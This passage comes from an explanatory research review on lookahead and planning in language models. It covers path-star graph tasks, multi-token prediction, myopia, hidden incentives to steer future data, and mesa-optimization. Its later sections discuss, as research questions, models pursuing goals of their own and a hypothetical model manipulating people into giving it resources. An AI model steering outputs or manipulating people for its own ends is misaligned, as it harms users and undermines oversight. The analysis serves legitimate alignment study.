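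Copying uses up the training signal from the later nodes, which could have taught the network to trace the path. It does not interfere directly with learning the first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large to predict only that step, its accuracy was still about chance, at 18.9 per cent with five arms.

### Learning to trace the path in stages

If the lack of easier versions of the task causes the failure, adding some should fix it, even with the shortcut still available. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tested several ways of adding them. Small transformers trained on the original kind of example still failed after 100 million graphs, even when each graph had only nine nodes.

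In one variation, the goal during training could be any node on an arm, not just the last. In the graph above, a model can choose the correct arm for goal 8 without tracing any links back, but it has to trace one link for goal 2 and two for goal 7. Transformers trained on these examples learned to solve small graphs whose goal was at the end of an arm. Mixing arms of different lengths also worked, as did training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs.

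Frydenlund concludes that a network must be able to break the task into smaller ones, but does not have to be kept from using the shortcut. However, none of the methods scaled well to larger graphs. The random order of the links also caused some of the difficulty, since a transformer processing one link cannot read the links after it. The task became learnable when each arm's links appeared in order, even with links from other arms in between.

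In another experiment, Frydenlund had models list the first and last node of every arm before writing the path. The models only had to follow each arm, yet they learned the task in just 4 of 80 runs, which suggests that choosing an arm is not the hard part. Frydenlund argues that the difficulty is reconstructing an arm rather than planning. But a model that writes the path forwards has to reconstruct an arm internally before it can choose one, so this does more to explain why lookahead is hard to learn here than to show that the task doesn't require it.

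Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) most clearly revised the original result in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on path-star with up to 50 million different graphs, 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used. They also calculated the loss on the whole text, including the list of links, while earlier studies had calculated it only on the path. The transformers reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on most graph shapes, but they failed when trained on the same number of examples with a loss on the path alone.

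Trainin and colleagues do not know exactly why predicting the list helps. It may give the network more of the easier lessons. Most nodes appear in two links, so the network can predict the list better if it notices which links share a node, which it must also do to trace a path. The finding matters for base models because developers normally train them to predict all of a text. Training them to predict only the answers is more typical of later tuning.

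Accuracy rose in two jumps with a long plateau between them. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as learning to follow single links and the second as learning to combine them. Larger transformers reached the second jump sooner but still went through both.

For comparison, they trained *diffusion* models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. These made only one jump, at about the same time as the transformers' first, and needed far fewer examples. They filled in the path backwards from the goal, so each step was a single lookup. When both kinds of model had to produce only the first step, they needed similar amounts of data. The diffusion models had therefore evidently needed fewer examples because they avoided lookahead, rather than because they learned it more easily.

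Next-token training can therefore produce lookahead on path-star, though the claim that it does so inefficiently has held up. The stronger view, that it cannot do so at all, has not disappeared. In *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Raghunathan still called standard left-to-right generation "fundamentally myopic".

### Training on more of the future

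Researchers have also tried *multi-token prediction*, in which extra output layers predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden state. A model given only 4 that must predict both 8 and 2 cannot get the 2 by copying from a revealed 8. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) studied a very small case with two arms and paths of three nodes. Transformers trained to predict two tokens learned to reason backwards from the goal, and a larger network on five arms showed a similar pattern of attention.

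Training a model to predict a few tokens further ahead is not always enough. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that models with four prediction heads still failed on graphs with five arms and a path length of five. A model trained instead to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved every test graph.

In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a summary of the future. In the simplest version, an extra output predicts which tokens will appear later, but not where. This summary includes the nodes near the goal, however long the path is. On graphs with two arms and path lengths of six and eight, the method reached perfect accuracy. Ordinary next-token training and standard multi-token training both failed on new graphs, and multi-token training did not solve the longer graphs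 even with four extra heads.

A list of later tokens is less useful in ordinary text, where much of the future is unpredictable or irrelevant. Mahajan and colleagues therefore trained a second language model to read backwards and used its hidden states as summaries of the later text. In models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, predicting these summaries improved results on mathematics and coding tests by up to 5 per cent. All the methods used the same data, but this one also required training the backward model.

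Multi-token prediction has mixed benefits on ordinary text. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict two tokens did no better on multiple-choice tests than a next-token model, and one trained to predict four did slightly worse. Both did somewhat better at summarising text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several such methods made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token. Success on path-star is therefore a poor guide to how much a training method will help a general language model.

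A milder version of the path-star problem appears in tasks with many correct answers. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write two "children" from a hidden family graph, followed by their shared "parent". The natural method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But teacher forcing shows the model both children before it predicts the parent, so the parent is easy to predict and learning to predict it teaches the model little about choosing the children.

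The model then has to learn directly which children are siblings. With 100 parents and ten children each, there are 1,000 parent-child links but 9,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so learning the pairs takes far more data. Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Combining teacherless training with ordinary training raised this score nearly fivefold for a 2-billion-parameter model.

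Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as inefficient use of data, not a complete failure, and expect the gap to shrink with more examples. Mahajan and colleagues found the same in a modified version of the task. Models trained with every method eventually wrote consistent families, but those that predicted learned summaries did so sooner.

### Longer horizons in other path-finding tasks

Ordinary next-token training has produced signs of lookahead on other graphs. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-3 model on an artificial grammar and on path-finding, using both next-token and multi-token prediction. They then measured how strongly the model's processing of a prompt was related to its later choices.

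Hidden states contain too many numbers for the researchers to measure this directly, so they trained an auxiliary network to compress the states. It assigns each group of hidden states one code from a fixed list and learns to reconstruct the originals from that code. One code summarised the hidden states of the whole prompt in every layer but the last, and another summarised the last-layer state from which the model chose a particular later token.

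The researchers then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated their *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the codes are unrelated, and one bit if each of two equally common prompt codes always leads to its own later code. Because the values depend on the compression, the researchers compared them only within each experiment.

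On the grammar, the prompt code's mutual information with upcoming tokens was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. On path-finding, it did not fall steadily. For four-node paths, the code shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with that of the first. For six-node paths, the values stayed fairly high along the whole path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal.

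That is plausible, but this measure has the same weakness as a probe. The prompt shows which nodes are linked to the goal, so a code that recorded those links would share information with the choice of the node before the goal, even if the model had not traced the rest of the path.

Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy, which shared no intermediate nodes. In cases where the model had found one correct route, the researchers measured how much information the prompt code shared with the other correct route and with the decoy:

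| Training | Path length | Information about the untaken route, relative to the decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 nodes | 7.60 | 92% |
| Multi-token | 4 nodes | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | 6 nodes | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6 nodes | 1.82 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1, so the models kept more information about a correct route they did not take than about a decoy that did not reach the goal. As in the chess experiments, this does not show that they compared the two. They may not even have represented the whole untaken route. Both correct routes end at the goal, so encoding only the goal's neighbours would be enough to favour the untaken route over the decoy.

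Accuracy is more direct evidence that the models had learned to find paths, at least short ones. Two of the three routes are correct, so the 60 per cent on longer paths is hard to judge without knowing how well guessing would do. Multi-token training helped on the longer paths but not on the short ones, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two methods overall.

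### Why one graph is learnable and another is not

Both tasks reward a model for finding a path through a graph, but the second offers easier intermediate steps. Its goal is always the same token, its paths are short, and its routes can have side branches. In an example from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, node 17 lies on a correct route and links to both 13, which leads to the goal, and 4, which is a dead end.

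At node 17, the model needs one step of lookahead to identify 13 as the node next to the goal, because copying the other end of a link is no longer enough. Choosing 17 in the first place takes two steps. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier nodes but the model must still choose the later ones, so it can learn the shorter lookup from each path before the longer one. The branching trees in Frydenlund's experiments may have helped for the same reason. Training on the same graphs without side branches would test this explanation.

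The lookahead described in earlier sections could also develop gradually. Choosing "an" requires anticipating only one word, and even a rough guess at the noun lowers the loss. In the task where Wu and colleagues had transformers add up ten sines, each stored sine removes part of the error, so a network can benefit before it has learned to store all ten. In the path-star task with a fixed length, learning part of the solution does not lower the loss in this way.

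GPT-2 Large failed path-star despite its earlier training on ordinary text, which probably contains lookahead problems of many lengths and so should make the longer ones easier to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories pose a similar problem. A writer may have to decide on a friend's secret motive before describing the apparent betrayal, but a model in training is given the betrayal before it has to predict the explanation. It could therefore learn to explain twists without learning to set them up. They did not test this, and stories differ from path-star because even a vague idea of the ending can help predict what comes before it.

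## Does training reward a model for making its own future text easier to predict?

Ordinary training on human text does not reward a model for making its own future text easier to predict. The whole document already exists, so the model's predictions cannot change what comes next. The model therefore does best by giving each continuation its real probability, however hard the text after it will be to predict. If its predictions could change the document, it could lower its average loss by steering towards a repeated phrase or a familiar formula, which is easier to continue. The argument depends on the text being fixed, and it fails for some of the ways developers now train models.

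### Three kinds of short-sightedness

AI safety researchers call a system *myopic* if it disregards the future, but a system can do this in several ways. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, which the pseudonymous writer janus drafted mostly with GPT-4, separates three:

- *Cognitive myopia*: the model does not think about the future at all.
- *Value myopia*: only the accuracy of the next prediction matters to the model.
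- *Consequence-blindness*: the model chooses its output without regard to any effect the output will have.

Next-token training doesn't reward a model for making its own future text easier to predict, because the training documents were already written and the model's predictions can't change them. In this sense the training is consequence-blind. It can still teach the model to look ahead. Anticipating a noun helps the model choose between "a" and "an" before it, so training doesn't make the model cognitively myopic. Nor does it make the model care only about the next token (value myopia), because errors on later tokens also adjust the computations at earlier positions, through the off-diagonal part of the gradient.

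Janus is interested in consequence-blindness because it removes a common reason to fear a capable system. A system that ignores the effects of its output has no instrumental reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. It may still write what a power-hungry character would say or do, because accurately predicting a story about such a character requires it.

### A worked example

Suppose that every text in the training data has two tokens. The first is A in 30 per cent of texts and B in the other 70 per cent. C always follows A, and one of eight equally likely tokens follows B. The second token is therefore much easier to predict after A than after B.

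Assume that the model has already learned what follows each token. Its loss on the second token is then zero after A and ln 8, or 2.08 nats, after B. If its input is the true text, the average second-token loss is 0.7 × 2.08 = 1.46 nats. The probability *q* that the model gave to A has no effect on this figure. It affects only the first-token loss,

−0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* is 0.3, the true frequency.

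Now suppose that developers change the procedure. The model draws the first token from its own probabilities, and the text continues from that token with the usual frequencies. Training still scores the first prediction against the original data. The second-token loss becomes (1 − *q*) ln 8, which falls as *q* rises. The losses, in nats, are:

| Probability given to A | First token | Second token, true text as input | Total | Second token, own token as input | Total |
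|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 1.46 | 2.07 | 1.46 | 2.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 2.41 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 1.46 | 3.10 | 0.21 | 1.85 |

With the true text as input, giving A any probability other than 0.3 raises the total loss. If the input is instead the model's own token, the total is lowest when A's probability is about 0.72. Even 0.9 gives a lower total than 0.3, although it makes the first prediction more than a nat worse.

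Training on fixed text doesn't reward steering when two continuations are equally common, either. If A and B were equally common, a model that gave A a probability of 0.6 would lose only 0.02 nats on average on the first token, but nothing later in the text would offset that loss.

### Giving up accuracy without steering

A model can nevertheless predict the present token less well for the sake of later ones, as pre-caching shows. Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, uses a small model to show why this differs from steering. It has three parts:

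- *f* reads the text *x* and produces an internal summary *y*.
- *g*₁ uses *y* to predict the next token, *z*₁.
- *g*₂ uses *y* and the true *z*₁ to predict the token after that, *z*₂.

The loss on *z*₁ trains *f* and *g*₁, and the loss on *z*₂ trains *f* and *g*₂. Because both predictions depend on *f*, improving one may worsen the other. Suppose the summary has room for only one of two facts. The first would determine *z*₁, which is otherwise one token with 90 per cent probability and another with 10 per cent. The second would determine *z*₂, which is otherwise equally likely to be either of two tokens. Keeping the first fact reduces the average loss by 0.33 nats and keeping the second reduces it by 0.69, so training favours the second.

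The model then predicts *z*₁ less accurately than it could have. But *g*₁ still gives the two candidates 0.9 and 0.1, the best probabilities given its information. It doesn't shift probability towards whichever token would make *z*₂ easier to predict, because the loss on *z*₂ never reaches *g*₁.

Oesterheld's example shows that *g*₁ also doesn't learn to leave useful notes in its output. Given the number 10, *g*₁ should predict the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and *g*₂ should predict the eleventh, 89. Suppose *g*₂ is too small to compute 89 from scratch. *g*₁ could output 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals, so that *g*₂ could just add 55 and 34. Training does not reward this, because the decimals make *g*₁'s prediction worse and *g*₂ never sees them, since it receives the true 55 instead. By the same reasoning, training on human text teaches a model to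 write out the steps of a calculation only to the extent that people wrote them out.

Steering requires that the model's output affect later losses and that training can credit that effect to the computation that produced the output. Feeding the model its own output would therefore not by itself make every part of it steer. If *g*₂ received *g*₁'s prediction, *g*₁ would still learn only from the loss on *z*₁. But training would now reward *f* for making *g*₁ produce something useful to *g*₂, unless the developers blocked that part of the gradient.

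### The case for expecting steering anyway

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by janus, argues that models like GPT-3 are better understood as simulators than as agents. It mentions several people who suggested that GPT might want to write text that makes its later predictions easier. This idea follows naturally from describing GPT as an agent that values accurate prediction. Such an agent would presumably also want easier prompts, better predictive abilities and protection from being switched off.

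One reader of the essay argued, without assuming that GPT is an agent, that a language model might predict the current token less accurately if this made the next one easier to predict. The reader added that a very capable model might make much less accurate predictions early on to manipulate people into giving it resources for later ones. Janus replied that nothing in training favours this, because a prediction never changes the text that the model has to predict next. The reader accepted the point.

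The objection does apply to some other ways of training. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The first learns from how well its images pass as real, so it can benefit from avoiding difficult subjects. *Simulators* gives the example of a network for anime pictures that always drew characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. A language model learning from a fixed document cannot avoid the difficult parts, because it must assign a probability to every token.

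Janus's reply concerns what training rewards, and janus acknowledged that this does not strictly limit what a trained network will do. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* points out that an imperfect model may find it much easier to check whether a text is consistent than to write a consistent one. If the model can tell from a mistake that it is reading its own output, prediction loss on real documents does not constrain what it does next.

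For example, suppose the training data often gives a large number followed by its two prime factors. A model that can multiply but cannot factor will usually write factors with the wrong product, and could then detect the error by multiplying them. If no training document contained such an error, training neither rewarded nor penalised any way of continuing after one. A tendency to steer towards predictable text could therefore survive in this situation, although the example gives no reason to expect one. A perfect predictor would not make such errors, because its own text would have exactly the same distribution as the training data.

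### Incentives that training can reveal

Outside ordinary training on fixed text, a system's predictions may influence its future data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether different learning methods exploit this influence. They distinguish an *absent* incentive, where the behaviour would not improve performance, from a *hidden* one, where it would but the learning method does not respond to the incentive. The incentive to steer future data is absent when a model trains on a fixed collection of human text. If a system's output affects its later data, the incentive is present, and the learning method determines whether it stays hidden.

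In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes all the randomness from one of the next targets.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. It adjusts each prediction using only the error on that prediction, so it doesn't reward the learner for making the next target easier. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets easier targets, scores better and is more likely to be copied. The loss function was the same, but with large populations the learners often came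 to make the distorted prediction.

Another test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round. But a learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers set the learners to count only the current reward, so a learner that ignores the effect on later rounds should defect. A simple learner did, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

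Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, failed without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The learner usually repeated its previous action, so its estimate for cooperating came mostly from rounds after it had cooperated, and its estimate for defecting mostly from rounds after it had defected. This sometimes made the two actions look about equally good. A correlation between a learner's present behaviour and its circumstances can therefore undo consequence-blindness even when the method uses only the current reward.

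Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles its users will click. They designed it so that showing an article increased interest in its subject, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more. The researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. This largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

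Population-based training on fixed text would not reproduce these failures. Copying the models with the lowest loss would favour accurate prediction, because no model could make the test documents easier to predict. The results matter for language models only where the models' output is used in training.

### Text written by earlier models

Developers increasingly train language models on text that other models wrote. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* says that almost all current language models probably learn partly from such text, including earlier models' answers to problems with checkable solutions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concludes that consequence-blindness partly breaks down when models are trained this way, but leaves the implications open.

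A reader of *How LLMs are and are not myopic* questioned whether training rewards a model for making its own future text easier to predict, since the model that learns from the text is not the one that wrote it. This objection is sound within a single training run, because the earlier model's text is fixed and the new model does best by predicting it accurately.

In the two-token example, suppose an earlier model wrote A 90 per cent of the time and its output makes up a tenth of the new training data. The share of A in the data rises from 30 to 36 per cent, and the new model learns to give A a probability of 0.36. The new model has some of the earlier model's bias, but training does not reward it for adding bias of its own. If the new model's output then replaces the earlier model's output in the training data, the share of A falls to 30.6 per cent.

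Selection can make the bias grow instead. Suppose each new model learns only from its predecessor's output, and developers keep every text beginning with A but discard half of those beginning with B, perhaps because the harder ending produces more mistakes. The probability of A then rises from 0.30 to 0.46, 0.63 and 0.77 over three rounds. Every model predicts its training data perfectly, and none has an incentive to steer during its own run. The filter causes the drift, much as copying the best learners did in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

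A model may also have to predict text that a close copy of itself wrote. The copy probably shares the model's tendencies, so the model's best prediction depends on what it tends to write itself. A high probability for A is accurate if both tend to write A, and a low probability is accurate if both tend to write B. Such self-confirming predictions are possible with text from the model's copies but not with fixed human text.

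### Reinforcement learning on a model's own output

Reinforcement learning removes consequence-blindness more directly. The model writes a whole answer, receives a reward and becomes more likely to write similar answers. Each token is part of the input for later tokens, so training can reward a token for its later effects. A comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes this point about o1, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on its written reasoning. Such a model can learn to write useful notes to itself, which next-token training did not reward *g*₁ for doing in the Fibonacci example.

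The reward is usually for a correct or well-liked answer rather than for predictable text, but the two can coincide. Suppose a model writes the first token itself and is rewarded for correctly guessing the second, which is certain after A but usually hard to guess otherwise. If the model writes A 30 per cent of the time, it will be right in about 39 per cent of cases, and always writing A would raise that to 100 per cent. A model rewarded for correct solutions may similarly learn to prefer methods it can carry out reliably, although the reward still measures correctness.

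### What tests on language models have found

Murphy and Megan seem to have run the earliest test for steering in language models, in the 2022 post that prompted gwern's experiment with tigers and orangutans. They call a model non-myopic if it can incur a higher loss on the next token to lower its total loss over several tokens. They prompted a model to choose at random between two options, labelled A and B. In the main set of 1,088 prompts, one option was a friendly greeting or similar text, and the other contained insults or false claims.

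The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two letters. The four base GPT-3 models gave them nearly equal probabilities on average. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, gave a clearly higher probability to the letter of the harmless option. On 1,122 control prompts, where both options were harmless or both were toxic, the tuned models gave the two letters similar probabilities.

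Murphy and Megan later realised that this may not be steering, because a model could avoid a letter just because it appeared beside toxic text in the prompt, without anticipating what it would write next. It had first looked like steering because the letters themselves are neutral and only the text after them could be objectionable. A commenter added that if a prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, an accurate predictor will also avoid the toxic option.

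OpenAI had tuned most of these models on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that human raters gave the top score. This is next-token training on selected text, so the selection could have produced the preference even though no model learned from the consequences of its own tokens. To separate the explanations, Murphy and Megan planned to test whether models avoided the toxic option more strongly when the prompt implied that they would have to repeat that option in full. They said the experiment was under way, but its results do not seem to have been published.

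The original experiment also provides little evidence about steering towards *predictable* text, which a base model might be expected to do. To test for this, Murphy and Megan suggested looking for a rare token that leads to very predictable text. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training data. Once, it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long string of the letter "a". Every other time, it is followed by ordinary English. An accurate model should give the symbol a probability of 0.01 per cent after "this". A much higher probability would suggest steering.

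Such a test could be very sensitive. Suppose the string lasts for 100 tokens and lowers the loss on each by 3 nats. Under the second procedure in the two-token example, where the text continues from the model's own choice, the model would minimize its total loss by giving the symbol a probability of about 99.7 per cent. Finding suitable tokens is difficult because it requires a thorough search of the training data. A small model trained on artificial text would avoid this problem, but there seems to be no published test of either kind.

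A language model could also play the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues, but the result would be harder to interpret. The game tests a method of learning, and a trained language model has no stated goal in the game. If an experimenter described the goal in a prompt, a model that cooperated might just be imitating a sensible human player. Fine-tuning the model with rewards for the current round would convey the goal more reliably, but it would also change the model being tested.

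### Does a model's own text become easier to predict?

Broader evidence comes from comparing a model's loss on human text with its *entropy*, which is its average loss on text sampled from its own probabilities. In the two-token example, both are 2.07 nats for a model whose probabilities match the data. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.53 nats but a loss of 3.10 on the real data. A model strongly steered towards predictable text should therefore have an entropy well below its loss on human text.

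Text generated by base models becomes harder for them to predict as it gets longer. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found this rise in entropy per word in both GPT-2 and an older kind of recurrent network. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) repeated the measurement on four families of models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss on human text stayed constant or fell slightly with length, but the entropy of their own text rose above that loss, and the gap kept growing.

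Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. A model occasionally samples a token that is rare in its training data. The unfamiliar context makes it less certain what should come next, so it samples more odd tokens. Larger models do only slightly better on ordinary text, where the fitted trend implies that a model with 100 times as many parameters would have a gap about a fifth smaller. For code, the gap would be about three quarters smaller.

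This is good evidence against strong steering in base models. Weak steering could still exist, because accumulating errors might raise entropy by more than steering lowers it. The result also fits the account of training on fixed text. If a model never receives its own output as input during training, then training doesn't reward it for making that output easy to continue, or for avoiding mistakes that make the output harder to continue.

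Tuned models look more like the steering model in the example. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises the loss on human text, and that the entropy of the largest tuned models falls too low. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models tuned with human feedback predict ordinary text poorly and concentrate on a more predictable part of what the base model might write. The tuned models also consistently produce certain stretches of text, called anchor spans, which can serve as a blueprint for a long answer. The paper suggests that a model that acts through its output may narrow its range to stay coherent.

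That explanation is plausible, but low entropy and a high loss on human text do not establish it. Developers can produce the same combination in a base model by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that makes likely tokens even more likely. Lowering it requires no information about later text.

The two-token example suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 reduces the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.26, because A was already the less likely token. Steering would increase that probability, because A leads to more predictable text. Researchers could look for the same difference in tuned models at places where the less likely token has the more predictable continuation.

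## Does a planned word show that the model has a goal?

A planned word shows that something in the network helps produce a later part of the text, which is not enough to show that the model has a goal. AI safety researchers worry about a stronger property, favouring some outcome for reasons other than accurate prediction. No published experiment seems to have found this in a base model, but few have tested for it.

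### The argument and its weak step

The argument from planning to goals has three premises:

1. The model represents a later outcome, such as the word "accountant".
2. That representation causes steps that bring the outcome about, such as writing "an".
3. Anything that does this is pursuing the outcome.

It follows that the model pursues the outcome.

There is good evidence that some models represent later words, but representing a word as likely is different from representing it as a goal. In the earlier example where "an" should get a probability of 0.7, an accurate predictor has to consider three professions at once, whereas a writer who simply wanted to reach "accountant" would have little use for the probability of "bookkeeper".

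The representation causes the outcome only when someone samples from the model. Suppose the same network processes a sentence that a person has already written. Its features for "accountant" become active at the same place and raise the probability of "an" in the same way, but here they only predict the text and don't affect it. If the person wrote "a bookkeeper", the network receives "a" as its next input, and "accountant" does not follow.

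The weakest premise is that anything that works this way is pursuing the outcome. A short program could pick a profession from a list, store it, print "an" or "a" according to its first letter, and then print the profession. The stored word causes both the later word and the article before it, so the program meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. But if it picked "accountant", few people would say that it had the goal of writing that word. If someone changed "an" to "a", the program would still print "accountant" next, as the Qwen-3 models sometimes did.

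The premise is easier to defend if "pursue" has a weaker meaning. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) define a goal functionally, as a state that the system forms before acting, can carry out in different ways, and keeps while doing so. They looked for such states in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned for programming, using 253 tasks with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes.

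The researchers found 122 attention heads whose outputs carry information about the next step. They inserted these outputs into a separate run of the model, where the prompt asked what operation was taking place but gave no clue to the answer. Three tokens before the code for a step began, the model's description matched that step more than 90 per cent of the time. When they inserted the outputs into a program in another language, the model carried out the same step there in up to 96 per cent of cases. (Another language model judged the matches and accepted partial ones.)

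This is much more flexible than the short program because the representation isn't tied to particular words. The model has goals under Sen Sharma and colleagues' definition, but a goal in this sense may come entirely from the prompt and disappear with it.

### Whose plan is it?

One response to the argument is that the plan reflects how people write rather than a goal of the model. People plan what they write, so a model that predicts their writing accurately has to represent their plans. If poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, a good predictor of poetry should represent the rhyme early, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

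This fits the view of language models as simulators, in which goals belong to the authors and characters that a model simulates. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* applies this view to power-seeking. When a model predicts a power-seeking character, it writes actions meant to gain power for the character, not for the model. Chess networks trained on game records are another example. They predict both White's and Black's moves, so any plans they represent serve two players who want opposite results.

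If a planned word reflects the text rather than a goal of the model's own, it should change when the prompt changes. This happened in the experiments on rhymes and articles, where the rhyme depended on the first line and the choice of "a" or "an" depended on the thing described.

Sen Sharma and colleagues found something similar over longer stretches of text. The representation of a step stays active while the model writes the code for it, but a transformer cannot simply pass a state along from token to token, because each transfer uses up a layer. To explain this, they propose that the model keeps rereading the task description, compares it with the code so far and works on what remains. They tested this by changing what the 122 heads read from the description while the model was partway through a step, and the model switched to a different step.

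In this case the goal is stored mainly in the prompt. Every prompt listed the steps, which made this result likely. A goal that no prompt mentioned would have to come from the network's parameters, and this experiment could not have detected one.

The simulator view explains why a pure predictor would contain plans, but it doesn't rule out that the network also has a goal of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, suggest that predicting human decisions might require a process similar to human judgement, including "internal motives". A system that can reason about how people optimize could probably use the same machinery to do its own optimization. So even if a particular plan only reflects the text being predicted, the network could use its ability to plan for other purposes.

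### What the training objective leaves open

A different response is that we can't infer from the training objective what the trained network pursues, if anything. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is *optimized for* from what it *optimizes*. People designed bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't optimize anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether it does this depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour.

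The *base objective* is the criterion used in training, which for a base model is the next-token loss. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is called a *mesa-optimizer*, and its own criterion is the *mesa-objective*. The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing during training. Suppose a system learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors are red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things, and either would score perfectly in training. The difference would appear only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

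Astral Codex Ten's 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token training to evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is thinking about numbers, not reproduction. The essay adds that, according to one influential theory, the brain learns largely by predicting its own sensory input, which is a closer parallel to next-token training.

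The essay's AI example is research on how Claude predicts the end of a line of text. Claude represents the number of characters so far as a position on a helix in six-dimensional space, and makes comparisons by rotating such shapes. Training on prediction produced this mechanism, but knowing that Claude predicts the next token explains almost nothing about how the mechanism works.

The essay is right that we can't infer a network's inner workings from its training objective, but this gives us no reason to think that a base model has some other goal. Claude's helix is strange, but in the example it helps predict a line break. The comparison with evolution is also limited, because human desires affected what people did and therefore how many children they had, while training on fixed text never rewards a base model for what its output brings about. A base model could therefore develop a preference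 for some outcome only if the preference helped prediction, or as a side effect that reduced accuracy only slightly.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might or might not produce an optimizer. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training can supply *P* bits and has to deal with *N* kinds of situation that each need a different policy. It could spend everything on ready-made rules, which gives each situation *P*/*N* bits. Or it could spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits wherever the network uses it. Each situation then gets

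(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, suppose *P* is 1,000 and building a search uses 400 of it but gives 20 bits for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds, rules alone give 100 bits each and the search option gives 80, so rules are better. With 100 kinds, rules give 10 bits each and the search option gives 26. Search is therefore better for diverse tasks, and ordinary text is extremely diverse.

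Other considerations make learned search less likely. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to process each token, and Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to discourage learned search. Gradient descent may also fail to find a search procedure if a partly learned one doesn't help, which is the difficulty that networks had with the path-star task. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a simple network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Leela Chess Zero's policy network plays well without the engine's external search, but researchers have so far found less than a full search inside it.

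### A network that learned to optimize

The best-studied example of learned optimization in a next-token predictor comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers on artificial sequences of vectors. In the simplest version, each vector is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence has a new matrix, so a network can't memorise it and has to estimate it from the earlier vectors in the sequence.

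Von Oswald and colleagues suspected that the networks do this by fitting a small model of their own. For vectors *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, this inner model is a matrix Φ that predicts each vector from the one before. The quantity to minimise is its error on the sequence so far:

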